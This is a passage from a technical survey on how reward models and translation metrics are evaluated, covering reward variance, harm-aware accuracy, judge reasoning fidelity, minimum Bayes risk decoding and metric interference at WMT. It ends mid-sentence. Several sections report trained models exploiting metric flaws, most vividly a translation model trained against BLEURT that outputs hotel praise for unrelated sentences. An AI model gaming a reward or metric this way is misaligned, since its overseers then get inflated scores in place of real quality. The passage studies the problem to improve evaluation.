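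### Low reward variance

A reward model can order every pair correctly and still give the policy very little to learn from if its scores are too close together. Suppose one reward model scores three answers to a prompt 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Both rank the answers in the same order, so their accuracy is identical. But if the policy writes each answer a third of the time, the variance of its rewards is 0.107 under the first model and 0.00007 under the second.

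The effect on training is easiest to see in a simplified policy with one adjustable number, called a logit, for each possible answer. Raising an answer's logit relative to the others makes it more likely. Training changes each logit at the rate

probability of the answer × (its reward − the policy's average reward).

The rate for the best of the three answers is 1/3 × 0.4 = 0.13 under the first reward model and 1/3 × 0.01 = 0.003 under the second, which is 40 times lower.

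*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* extends this to language models in general. The researchers prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance over the training prompts)^(−1/3).

This holds for the true reward as well as for the reward model's own score. In the example, the variance differs by a factor of 1,600, so the minimum time differs by a factor of about 12. The actual slowdown can be larger, as it is for the simplified policy.

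A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy arbitrarily slowly, and a very inaccurate one can train it quickly. Suppose there are 1,000 possible answers. A reward model that scores the one good answer far above the rest, but ranks the other 999 in reverse order, is right on only 0.2% of pairs. The policy still quickly learns to give the good answer, provided it already gives it occasionally.

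Variance also depends on the policy. If a reward model's scores differ only among answers that a policy never writes, the scores have no variance for that policy, although the reward model might work well for another one. This may be one reason Malik and colleagues found that reward models worked best for policies of their own lineage.

### Experiments on reward variance

The main experiment used Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, as the policy and ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. The researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true reward's scores without changing the order of the answers. They put all scores on a common scale and trained the policy with RLOO, a method that compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

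| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of training prompts with the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True order, reduced gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

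After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward. For accuracy, the correlation was −0.28 on the policy's answers and −0.51 on the dataset's. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The perfectly accurate reward model with reduced gaps raised true reward clearly more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised true reward more than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the gains from imperfect models levelled off sooner than those from the true reward and could reverse.

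The evidence for variance is weaker than these correlations suggest. Variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rank the five trained reward models in the same order, so only the artificial sixth model can separate the two explanations. That model is an extreme case. It multiplies the true reward by 0.001 on half of the prompts, so the policy learned almost nothing from them. This confirms that accuracy doesn't guarantee fast training, but it doesn't show that real reward models often have this fault.

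The table also shows that testing on other models' answers can mislead. Of the five reward models, the one most accurate on the dataset's answers was the least accurate on the policy's own. The researchers report that such reward models trained policies poorly and tended to cause over-optimization. The source of the test answers made little difference in the experiment with swapped labels, but all the reward models in that experiment were trained on the same answers. Developers who download a reward model are closer to the situation in the table, since the model has usually not been trained on their policy's answers.

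High variance was not enough to make a reward model train a good policy either. In a second experiment, the researchers tried four public reward models on several small policies, and the best reward model changed from policy to policy. One of the four, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but because it was inaccurate, the true reward did not rise to match.

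### When training normalizes rewards within each prompt

Many developers now train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward and, in its standard form, divides by the group's standard deviation. The scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 then become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and so do 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. The two reward models therefore train the policy in the same way, despite their difference in variance. The division would also correct the artificial sixth model's scores, because it cancels any factor that multiplies all the scores for a prompt.

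In the main experiment, the researchers instead normalized each reward model's scores with a single average and standard deviation, calculated over 5,000 answers to 500 prompts. This leaves prompts with small gaps at a disadvantage.

They also divided each reward model's scores by the square root of its average variance over prompts, and the original variance was still related to training speed. The theorem cannot explain this result, because the division gives every reward model the same average variance. The remaining differences in training speed must come from something that accompanied high variance before the division, such as accuracy on the policy's own answers or an even spread of variance over prompts.

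Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by a constant did not change the trends in preliminary tests. One likely reason is that, as the researchers warn, this also amplifies noise. Another is that they used Adam, an optimizer that adjusts for the overall size of the updates.

Part of the argument still holds when scores are normalized within each prompt. If a reward model gives every answer in a group the same score, there are no differences to rescale, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. This can easily happen with LLM judges that use few score values. Normalization can also magnify errors. Suppose a reward model scores the policy's usual answers 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 and a rare, excellent one 0.90. Most groups will not contain the rare answer, and in those groups normalization enlarges the gaps of 0.01. If the reward model ranks the three usual answers in the wrong order, the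 policy learns that order as quickly as it would if the gaps were large.

### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

A reward model's errors also differ in how much they affect training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses this with a policy similar to the simplified one above. It starts from the same rate of change, in which an answer's probability rises only if its reward is above the policy's current average, and rises faster the more often the policy already writes that answer.

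Two kinds of reward model error are therefore mostly harmless. If the model scores an answer wrongly but still below the policy's average, the answer generally does not become more likely. If the policy almost never writes the answer, its score has little influence in either direction.

The best-known harmful error is scoring a bad answer above the best one, since the policy then learns to write the bad answer. Giving a bad answer a middling score can also do harm, because common answers with middling scores can stall training. For the same reason, scoring a mediocre answer too low can help.

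Suppose a policy writes the best answer 1% of the time and a mediocre one 20% of the time, and spreads the remaining 79% over many bad answers. The answers' true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, respectively, the values Shang and colleagues used in a simulation.

| | Probability | Rate of change under the true reward | Rate if the mediocre answer scores −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer | 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
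| Mediocre answer | 0.20 | 0.284 | −0.004 |
| All bad answers together | 0.79 | −0.300 | −0.016 |

Under the true reward, the mediocre answer's logit rises 17 times as fast as the best answer's. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the best answer becomes less likely at first. The policy soon writes the mediocre answer almost every time, and the average reward approaches 0.8. Learning then slows because the rewards hardly differ from one sampled answer to the next. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer scores above average, so training makes it more likely from the start.

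Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough. If p is the best answer's initial probability, training on the true reward takes at least on the order of p^(−14/13), while training with the helpful error takes at most on the order of 1/p. For an answer that the policy initially writes once in a million times, these bounds differ by a factor of only about 3, apart from constants, so the proof guarantees a long delay only in extreme cases. The result also assumes that learning about one answer does not affect another. If the mediocre answer resembles the best one, moving towards it need not be an obstacle and may even be necessary.

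Measuring variance before training would not reveal this problem. In the example, the initial variance is 0.54 under the true reward and 0.04 with the helpful error, so a developer who chose by variance would pick the true reward, which is the slower option. Shang and colleagues make the same point about their theorem. The variance starts high and collapses once the policy settles on the mediocre answer.

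The stall also occurred with a real language model under GRPO. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two added requirements, such as starting the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave half a point for each requirement met, and the other gave a full point only if the response met both. When the policy initially met one requirement much more often than the other, half points could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. In some runs, though, half points worked well and the all-or-nothing reward failed, especially when the policy almost never met both requirements at the start of training.

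### Accuracy weighted by harm

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to adjust the accuracy metric. Harm-aware accuracy does not count a wrongly ordered item as an error if all rejected answers score below the reward model's average score for the policy's own answers to that prompt. Suppose the preferred answer scores 1.0, the rejected one 1.5 and the policy's answers 2.0 on average. The order is wrong, but training would not push the policy towards the rejected answer. Another variant gives more weight to items whose answers the policy is likely to write.

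The adjustment works poorly if the test answers are much worse than the policy's own, because nearly all of them then score below the average and any reward model gets close to 100%.

To compare the measures, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, three times each, and again used ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher rank correlation with the gain in true reward than ordinary accuracy did. Training with the reward model that had the highest harm-aware accuracy also usually achieved more of the possible gain than training with the one that had the highest ordinary accuracy. Weighting by probability did not consistently help.

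Even so, the correlations were below 0.4 for every measure, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The improvement is more credible because it also appeared with several policies, on a second dataset, with a different true reward, and when a GPT model judged the policies. But it was slight, and prediction remained poor.

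Those results come from accuracy measured on the prompts used for training. When Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead, it correlated negatively with the gains, and choosing reward models by it lost much more of the achievable gain. They conclude that developers should test reward models on prompts close to their training data. But RewardBench 2 also differs from that data in its answers, so the prompts, the answers, or both could explain the worse results.

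The correlations were much higher in the experiment with swapped labels, where accuracy reached a rank correlation of 0.61 with PPO results. Those ten reward models differed only in how noisy their labels were. Shang and colleagues used public reward models of different origins, which are what developers usually choose between. Such models can have the same accuracy but make very different errors.

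### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

When an LLM judge explains its choices, the explanations may show which errors to expect. *R-Align* gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One answer offers comfort, with advice in a bulleted list, and the other gives a clinical account of anxiety. A judge correctly prefers the first answer, but only because the list is easy to scan. A policy trained with this judge might learn to write more lists instead of showing more sympathy.

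The researchers measured how often this happens. For each pair, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation of why the preferred answer was better. It merged three people's written reviews for HelpSteer3, but had only the label for PPE and RewardBench 2. Gemini then checked whether the judge's explanation named the same decisive reasons. The fidelity score is the share of pairs on which the judge has both the right verdict and matching reasons.

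This score differed between the two judges whose policies had diverged sharply in training. On HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B had an accuracy of 74.1% and RRM-32B had 74.7%. But the reasons did not match in 40% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts and 59% of RRM-32B's, so their fidelity scores were 44.5% and 30.6%. In training, each answer earned +1 if the judge preferred it to a fixed reference answer and −1 otherwise. A difference in reward scale therefore cannot explain why one policy improved and the other got worse.

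The researchers also correlated the fidelity score with the policies' average results. The last two columns leave out RRM-32B, so they cover only six judges.

| Benchmark | Verdict accuracy | Fidelity score | Verdict accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity score, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.947 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.924 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.220 | 0.963 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

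The fidelity score predicted the results better on all three benchmarks, with or without RRM-32B. But most of the contrast on HelpSteer3, 0.947 against 0.366, comes from RRM-32B. Without it, the figures are 0.90 and 0.81, a difference far too small to mean much with six judges. The six are also closely related, since all are versions of Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B.

Better evidence comes from training policies with two versions of each judge, one trained to give correct verdicts and the other to give correct verdicts with matching reasons. The two 8B versions had almost the same accuracy on HelpSteer3 (72.9% and 73.1%), but the policies trained with them averaged 57.6 and 59.7. The 14B versions had accuracies of 75.5% and 76.3%, and their policies averaged 59.4 and 61.7. Training on verdicts alone raised the 14B judge's accuracy by 1.4 points, while the share of its correct verdicts with mismatched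 reasons grew from 40% to 47%.

The judges trained on reasons also learned from two stronger models. Gemini wrote their reference explanations, and GPT-OSS-120B checked their reasoning during training. The policies trained with these judges may have improved because of that extra help, whether or not the explanations reflect how the judges reach their verdicts. The fidelity score may also partly measure resemblance to Gemini, which had by far the lowest rate of mismatched reasons when it checked its own work. On PPE, Gemini had to guess why an anonymous user had voted for an answer. Gemini's decisions had an F1 of 0.90 against human annotators, but that check covered only 53 explanations, all by one judge on HelpSteer3.

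### Whether correlation with human scores would do better

Switching from accuracy to correlation would not solve most of these problems. Kendall's tau also ignores the size of the gaps between rewards, and Pearson's r reflects their relative size but not the overall scale. Rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 have a Pearson correlation of 1 with human scores of 90, 50 and 10, and so do rewards of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. In the noise model from *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, d is the square of Pearson's r between measured and true reward, so accuracy and correlation give the same information.

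Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), a translation measure, would detect the artificial reward model with reduced gaps. It pools the score differences from all prompts, so it is sensitive to gaps that are much smaller on some prompts than on others. If the true scores are equally spread on both halves of the prompts, shrinking the model's gaps a thousandfold on one half lowers PDP from 1 to about 0.71, while accuracy and the average within-prompt correlation remain perfect. PDP would not change if the gaps shrank by the same factor on every prompt.

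No measure of agreement with the true reward can detect the stall on mediocre answers. The true reward would score perfectly on any such measure, yet it trains a policy more slowly than a reward model with one helpful error does. To predict the stall, a test must also account for how often the policy writes each answer, which harm-aware accuracy does only roughly.

Correlation would also fail to detect most verdicts that are right for the wrong reasons. If the better answers in a test set usually contain lists, a judge that scores answers with lists higher will agree with both the human scores and the human choices. Pairs in which the worse answer has the more attractive style, like those in RM-Bench, can reveal this bias under either measure.

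The direct comparison of accuracy and correlation also used another reward model's scores in place of human ones. Those scores are finely graded and don't vary between annotators, whereas human scores are noisy and often tied. Accuracy and correlation did about equally well in that experiment, but this may not hold for human ratings.

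## Translation metrics used as optimization targets

Metrics that agree well with human scores are also useful for building translation systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 of the 36 participating teams chose their outputs with minimum Bayes risk decoding, which selects translations by metric score, and nine used a metric that needs no reference translation. Systems built this way produce more of whatever the metric scores highly, including translations it overrates. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "metric interference" for cases where developers build and evaluate a system with the same metric or related ones.

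### Re-ranking, minimum Bayes risk decoding and training

Re-ranking is best-of-n selection with a metric that scores each candidate against the source and needs no reference.

Many metrics do need a reference, and none exists when a system translates a new text. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses the other candidates as stand-ins. Write y1 to yn for the candidates and u(y, yj) for the metric's score of candidate y when yj serves as the reference. Then

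chosen translation = the candidate y with the highest (1/n) × Σ u(y, yj),

where the sum runs over all n candidates. Suppose a metric gives candidates A and B a similarity of 0.9, A and C 0.5, and B and C 0.3, with 1 for any candidate compared with itself. The averages are 0.80 for A, 0.73 for B and 0.60 for C, so the system outputs A. A translation that contains something invented usually resembles few of the others and loses.

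Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding also carries the metric's weaknesses into the translations it selects. If a metric barely penalizes a wrong number, a candidate with the wrong number scores almost as well as one with the right number. A 2022 case study used MBR decoding to show that COMET had this weakness for numbers and names. *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller and Sennrich, 2021) traces biases in the length of MBR translations and in their frequency of common words to the metrics used for decoding.

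In reinforcement learning, the metric takes the place of the reward model, and training raises the expected score

Σ P(y | x) × metric(y, reference),

where x is the source, P(y | x) is the model's probability of producing translation y, and the sum runs over possible translations. After training, the system no longer needs the metric to translate. Metrics can also influence a model less directly, by selecting its training data or by ranking translations for preference training, as ReMedy did for ALMA-13B.

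### Why measured gains exceed real gains

As with noisy reward models, only part of the gain measured by a noisy metric is real. Suppose a system samples 20 translations of a sentence, and their true quality and the metric's independent errors are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. The top score is on average 2.6 points above the mean, but the true quality of that translation is on average only 1.3 points above the mean.

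A second metric measures the gain correctly only if its errors are unrelated to those of the first.

| Metric used to measure the gain | Correlation with true quality before selection | Measured gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The metric that chose the translation | 0.71 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Another metric, errors correlated 0.5 with the first | 0.71 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Another metric, unrelated errors | 0.71 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

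All three metrics have the same correlation with true quality, so they would look equally good in a study of ordinary outputs. Their differences appear only after using the metrics to select outputs.

### Training against BLEURT

The example assumes that errors are random, but training can exploit systematic errors. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) first trained translation models in the ordinary way, then continued training them against one metric at a time. They used minimum risk training, a method closely related to reinforcement learning that raises the expected score over a small set of candidates, in this case 12 per sentence.

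An English–German model trained against BLEURT began to translate unrelated sentences as praise for a hotel's location and staff. Two versions of this text, differing only in one capital letter, made up 1,075 of its 3,003 test translations. BLEURT scored the text 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." Over the whole test set, the model's BLEURT score rose by 15%, while its BLEU score fell to nearly zero and its COMET score became negative.

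The researchers found many hotel reviews in the model's training corpus, which probably made such sentences easy for it to produce. BLEURT was trained partly on similar corpora, and the researchers suspect this is why it didn't penalize them. Training against BARTScore, another neural metric, produced a German–English model that repeated "Mallorca!" over and over.

The collapse depended on the metric, the language pair and the length of training. Training against BLEURT caused it on English–German and English–Chinese but not on the three pairs into English. COMET scores rose along with BLEURT scores early in the English–German run, before the collapse. Training against COMET caused no collapse, although it lowered BLEU by 15% on English–German. That drop does not necessarily mean the translations got worse, since a good translation can use different words from the reference.

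Combining BLEURT with BERTScore, which compares representations of the words in the translation and the reference, prevented the collapse. Yan and colleagues measured the variety of the outputs by their entropy. The model trained on BLEURT alone had an entropy of 6.58 bits, about the same as if it had used 96 sentences equally often. With the combined reward, entropy was 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 sentences, which means practically every output was different. COMET scores also rose, although COMET was not part of the reward. But the researchers collected no human ratings, so the experiment doesn't show how much the translations improved.

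### Bias toward the metric used in decoding

*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) compared metric scores with human ratings of MBR translations. Neural metrics overestimated the quality of translations selected with them or with other neural metrics. Human raters scored translations selected with a combination of several metrics higher than those selected with a single metric.

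In the numerical example, averaging two metrics with unrelated errors would raise the real gain from 1.3 to 1.5 points, which is one reason to combine metrics. But a developer who puts every good metric into the combination has none left for the evaluation that the optimization hasn't affected.

Pombal and colleagues used the translation model Tower-v2-7B to compare MBR decoding with greedy decoding, which picks the most probable next word at each step and uses no metric. The model sampled 20 candidate translations for each source text in the WMT 2023 data.

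| English–Chinese | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX without reference (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.2 | 87.2 | 72.9 | 1.34 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.8 | 88.4 | 72.6 | 1.17 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.9 | 87.1 | 74.3 | 1.18 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.5 | 87.2 | 72.8 | 1.32 |

COMET and BLEURT each score their own selections highest, and each scores greedy decoding slightly above the other's selections. MetricX scores both sets of selections above greedy decoding, while chrF scores both much lower. These scores alone do not show whether MetricX shares the other metrics' errors or chrF penalizes good translations for using different words. COMET and BLEURT agreed on the other three language pairs, so a developer who checked one against the other would usually have seen an improvement.

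LLM judges had the same bias. On Chinese–English translation, MBR decoding with Prometheus 2, a language model built for evaluation, raised the Prometheus 2 score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered the COMET score from 81.6 to 80.8.

To separate interference from real improvement, Pombal and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter model with its 70-billion-parameter version, both under greedy decoding. COMET and chrF agreed on whether the larger model did better for more than 70% of segments. When they compared the smaller model with and without MBR decoding, the two metrics agreed on about 63% of segments, so the conflict between the system averages came from the remaining third or so. On segments where chrF did not change, COMET rose by nearly 2 points on average.

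A similar comparison with human scores, on WMT's 2024 English–Chinese data, showed the same distortion. This evidence is weaker because it compares two different models, the 70-billion-parameter Tower with COMET-based MBR decoding and GPT-4, so COMET may overrate Tower for reasons other than decoding.

Filtering training data had milder effects. Pombal and colleagues trained copies of a small model, Gemma-2B, on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million, chosen at random or by one of three metrics. Each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection, but most metrics scored the models trained on filtered data above the one trained on random data. CometKiwi's selection raised every score on every language pair, even BLEU and chrF. The experiment had no human ratings, so it cannot show which filter was best.

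### Correcting the scores of optimized systems

Pombal and colleagues also tried to correct the metric's bias. Their method, MintAdjust, learns to predict COMET scores from the scores of other metrics, using translations from systems that were not optimized on COMET. It then replaces each new translation's COMET score with the predicted one, which removes much of the excess when the COMET score is far higher than the other metrics would suggest. The other metrics can be biased too, but the researchers expect their biases to partly cancel out.

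The test used WMT's 2024 data, where automatic metrics had ranked Tower-v2 with COMET-based MBR first in all 11 language pairs, but human annotators had not ranked it first in all of them. The table gives soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) on system pairs that include Tower. The last column covers only Tower's comparisons with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Evaluator | All pairs with Tower | Pairs with strong systems |
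|---|---|---|
| COMET, used in Tower's decoding | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX-XL | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| XCOMET-XL | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

MintAdjust matches plain COMET on all pairs and is only 0.007 ahead on the strong ones, so the paper's claim of a more accurate ranking rests on a very small difference. A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems reached 0.866, but the researchers found it by comparing variants on the test data. The more useful result may be that switching to another neural metric did not help. Switching to chrF made the ranking much worse, so a biased metric can still rank a system better than an unbiased but weak one.

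### WMT 2025 without the tuned systems

Lavie and colleagues looked for the same problem in the 2025 metrics task. They recomputed every evaluator's SPA using only translation systems that were very unlikely to have been tuned on metrics, mainly general LLMs and public translation services.

| Evaluator | All systems | Selected systems | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation-only sentinel | 0.572 | 0.684 | +0.112 |
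| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 | +0.060 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.526 | 0.551 | +0.025 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 | −0.001 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.764 | −0.006 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.849 | 0.840 | −0.009 |
| Command R7B, prompted | 0.568 | 0.478 | −0.090 |

The organizers conclude that tuning had lowered COMET's agreement with human scores, and that older metrics and strong LLM judges were not affected because developers seldom tune on them. The implied effect is large. If six of 20 systems were removed, 91 of the 190 pairs would remain. COMET-22 would then have to average only about 0.65 on pairs that include a removed system to average 0.709 on all pairs and 0.770 on the remaining ones.

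The sentinel complicates this explanation because it gained almost twice as much as COMET-22, even though developers had little reason to tune on a metric that ignores the source. Interference between related metrics could be the cause. Both metrics start from the same language model, XLM-RoBERTa, and were trained on WMT's human scores, so a system tuned on COMET may also score well on the sentinel.

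But the same result would appear if these metrics overrated fluent output from specialized translation systems, tuned or not. The selection kept mostly general LLMs and commercial services and removed mostly competition entries, many of them small models, so it separated systems by type as well as by tuning. CometKiwi-22 also fits the tuning explanation poorly, because it gained only 0.025 even though metrics of its kind are popular for filtering and re-ranking.

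Removing systems also changes the range of quality that evaluators have to distinguish. Command R7B, a small LLM that few developers would choose as a tuning target, lost 0.090, more than COMET-22 gained. A change in the pool can therefore change an evaluator's score this much without any tuning on that evaluator. But the scores of BLEU, BERTScore and GPT-4.1 hardly changed, so the remaining systems were not simply easier for every evaluator to rank. Removing the same number of untuned systems with similar human scores would show how much of the gain comes from the pool, but the organizers report no such control.

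Tuning also cannot explain most of COMET-22's fall behind the older metrics. In the 2024 results, which *MetaMetrics-MT* (2024) reproduces, COMET-22 had an SPA of 0.833 and BLEU had 0.663. COMET-22 went from leading BLEU by 0.170 to trailing it by 0.061 in 2025, a swing of 0.231. Removing the tuned systems brought the two metrics level, which undoes only about a quarter of that swing. The comparison is rough because the 2024 task covered three language pairs and included Tower with COMET-based decoding. Other differences between the two years probably matter more than tuning.

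### Optimized systems in human evaluation

The 2025 translation results contain clear examples of inflated scores. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human annotators placed it considerably below the best systems. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* reports English–Czech scores on which the trained metrics and an LLM judge differed.

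| System | CometKiwi-XL | XCOMET-XL | GPT-4.1 as judge | Best human rank in any language pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 0.639 | 89.4 | 1–3 |
| Laniqo | 0.643 | 0.608 | 69.9 | 12–17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.633 | 0.574 | 91.5 | 1 |
| Claude 4 | 0.606 | 0.522 | 83.0 | 2–4 |

Laniqo, a 9-billion-parameter system that used MBR decoding and re-ranking, beat Gemini and Claude on the two trained metrics, but the judge scored it far below both. Its human ranks support the judge's scores, although the best ranks come from different language pairs. A system that scores much higher on trained metrics than with the judge is worth examining more closely.

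LLM judges may lose this advantage, because some teams had already used GEMBA-ESA, the judging prompt behind the scores in the table, directly as a reward model. GPT-4.1's agreement with humans did not rise when Lavie and colleagues removed the tuned systems, which suggests that tuning to the prompt had done little to reduce that agreement by 2025.

Optimization may still have helped the systems whose scores it inflated. Shy-hunyuan-MT was the best system in the track for open models of up to 20 billion parameters, where it reached the top group in 10 language pairs. Algharb, a 14-billion-parameter system that combined preference training, MBR decoding and re-ranking, held first place alone in the human evaluation of English–Chinese. Wenyiil, which used the same methods and the same base model, Qwen 3 14B, ranked between first and third on English–Ukrainian. But two other systems that used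 this base model, preference training and MBR decoding ranked no higher than seventh and fourteenth, respectively, in any language pair. Kocmi and colleagues did not test these systems without their metrics, so the rankings cannot show how much the metrics contributed.

Better evidence comes from testing the same model with and without the metric. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2022) found that MBR decoding with BLEURT significantly improved human ratings over standard decoding. *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization* (Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues, 2025) used a reference-free metric to choose the preferred translations for a variant of DPO, and human evaluation confirmed that the trained model had improved.

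Optimizing for BLEURT thus improved translations in one study and ruined them in another, probably because MBR decoding can choose only among translations the model already produces. A good model rarely produces a hotel review as a translation of an unrelated sentence, but training against the metric can make such an output common. Pombal and colleagues expect interference to be stronger when a metric chooses the output directly than when it acts through the model's parameters. Their comparison of decoding with data filtering supports this, but the BLEURT collapse shows that training against a metric can do far more damage than either.

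### Testing metrics on outputs optimized against them

A correlation study on untuned outputs measures how often a metric errs on the translations that systems currently produce, but not how it scores translations that become common only when someone optimizes for it. The hotel sentence would almost never appear in an ordinary test set, so BLEURT could score it far too high without lowering its correlation. Even a very large set of human ratings would not reveal the problem if all the translations came from untuned systems.

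WMT's data now include optimized systems, but usually without an untuned version of the same model. A better test would take one translation model, produce outputs with and without optimization on the metric, and have annotators score both without knowing which is which. If the metric rises by 4 points but human scores rise only as much as they normally would with a 2-point metric gain, about half of the measured gain is real. Scoring the same outputs with other metrics would show which of them also overstate the gain and are therefore unsafe as a check.

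Repeating the test with more candidates or longer training would show when human scores stop rising. Testing only one setting could miss this point, since the English–German model scored better on several metrics before it collapsed. One language pair would not be enough either, because optimizing for BLEURT caused no collapse in translation into English.

Such tests are expensive because they require new human ratings. Existing ratings cannot be reused, since the optimized translations are produced only after someone has built the metric and optimized against it. Pombal and colleagues cite the lack of suitable human ratings as an obstacle to studying interference from preference training. A metric that passes could still fail with a stronger model or a different training method, so developers would need new ratings when they optimize harder than the test did.

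## Tests built for one use: choosing outputs, ranking systems, saving human ratings

Optimized outputs need new human ratings, but researchers can still use existing ratings for tests more specific than general agreement. They can have the evaluator make a real decision about outputs that people have already rated, such as which translations to keep, and then use the ratings to check how good the decision was.

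### Keeping good translations and discarding bad ones

In a second paper from 2024, Perrella and colleagues, who built the sentinel metrics, designed such a test for filtering. They took WMT's 2023 data and called a translation good if its MQM score was at least −4, which allows up to four minor errors but no major one. A stricter label, perfect, required a score of at least −1. The metric keeps every translation that reaches a threshold. Precision is now the share of kept translations that are good, and recall the share of good ones kept. The researchers combined the two as

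F = 1.5 × precision × recall / (0.5 × precision + recall).

This formula gives precision more weight than F1 does, because a bad translation that passes the filter damages the data, while losing a good one is mostly a waste. F is 82% with 90% precision and 70% recall, and 76% with the two figures swapped. F1 is 79% in both cases.

The researchers chose each metric's threshold to give the highest possible F-score on the test data. On Chinese–English, the prompted judge GEMBA-MQM reached 81.6%, and xCOMET-QE-Ensemble, a trained metric that needs no reference, reached 81.4%. BLEURT-20 was lowest at 75.8%. Recognizing perfect translations was harder. The best result was 68.5%, from xCOMET-Ensemble, which uses a reference.

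Like the Arabic F1 scores at WMT 2025, these percentages have a high baseline. If two thirds of the translations were good, a filter that kept everything would score 75%. The gap between 75.8% and 81.6% therefore means little unless we know what share of the translations were good.

Precision was almost always lower than recall, even though the formula favours precision. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024) offers a likely reason. It found that metrics are insensitive to small differences in quality, especially when the translations are good and similar. Most of the mistakes are mild. The translations that the best metrics wrongly kept missed the human cut-off by about three minor errors on average.

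A bigger practical problem is that the best threshold differs between datasets. For MetricX-23-QE-XL, which the researchers recommend for filtering, the best threshold for identifying good translations was −3.57 on the 2023 data and −5.45 on the 2022 data. A developer who used the 2022 threshold on the 2023 data would have kept translations that the better threshold rejects. When the researchers chose thresholds on the 2022 data, every F score fell, but the metrics ranked in much the same order. The test is therefore more useful for choosing a metric than for setting its threshold.

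### Picking the best of fifteen translations

The same paper tests re-ranking, in which a metric scores 15 translations of each Chinese source text and the highest-scoring one is chosen. Precision here is the share of the metric's top-scored translations that humans also put first. If three translations tie for the metric's top score and humans put one of them first, the metric gets a third of a point, the chance of picking that translation at random.

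Metrics scored between 30% and 43%, with xCOMET-Ensemble highest at 43.2%, just ahead of GEMBA-MQM at 42.6%. The translations that the top metrics picked averaged about −2.5 on MQM, compared with −0.67 for the translations that humans rated best, a difference equivalent to almost two minor errors per text.

The top metrics were similar in both tests, but their order changed. xCOMET-QE-Ensemble, which doesn't use references, had one of the two highest scores for separating good translations from bad ones, but the version with references was better at picking the best translation. The other metrics that came in both versions were also better at picking the best translation with references, in all three language pairs.

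Even with minimum Bayes risk decoding, which needs no human reference, the reference-based metrics tended to beat the reference-free ones. The researchers therefore recommend MetricX-23-QE-XL for filtering and MetricX-23-XL or COMET for re-ranking.

The two tests also group the translations differently. A corpus that needs filtering usually has one translation per source, so the researchers calculated precision and recall for each translation system over all its sources. A metric can score higher by recognizing easy sources, as in any pooled comparison, but that is legitimate here because a real filter would benefit in the same way.

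The re-ranking test only approximates the real task, because its candidates come from 15 different systems, while a developer would often sample hundreds of candidates from a single system.

### How much of the possible gain an LLM judge recovers

Precision at picking the best output treats a near miss and a disaster alike. Landesberg measures the quality gained instead:

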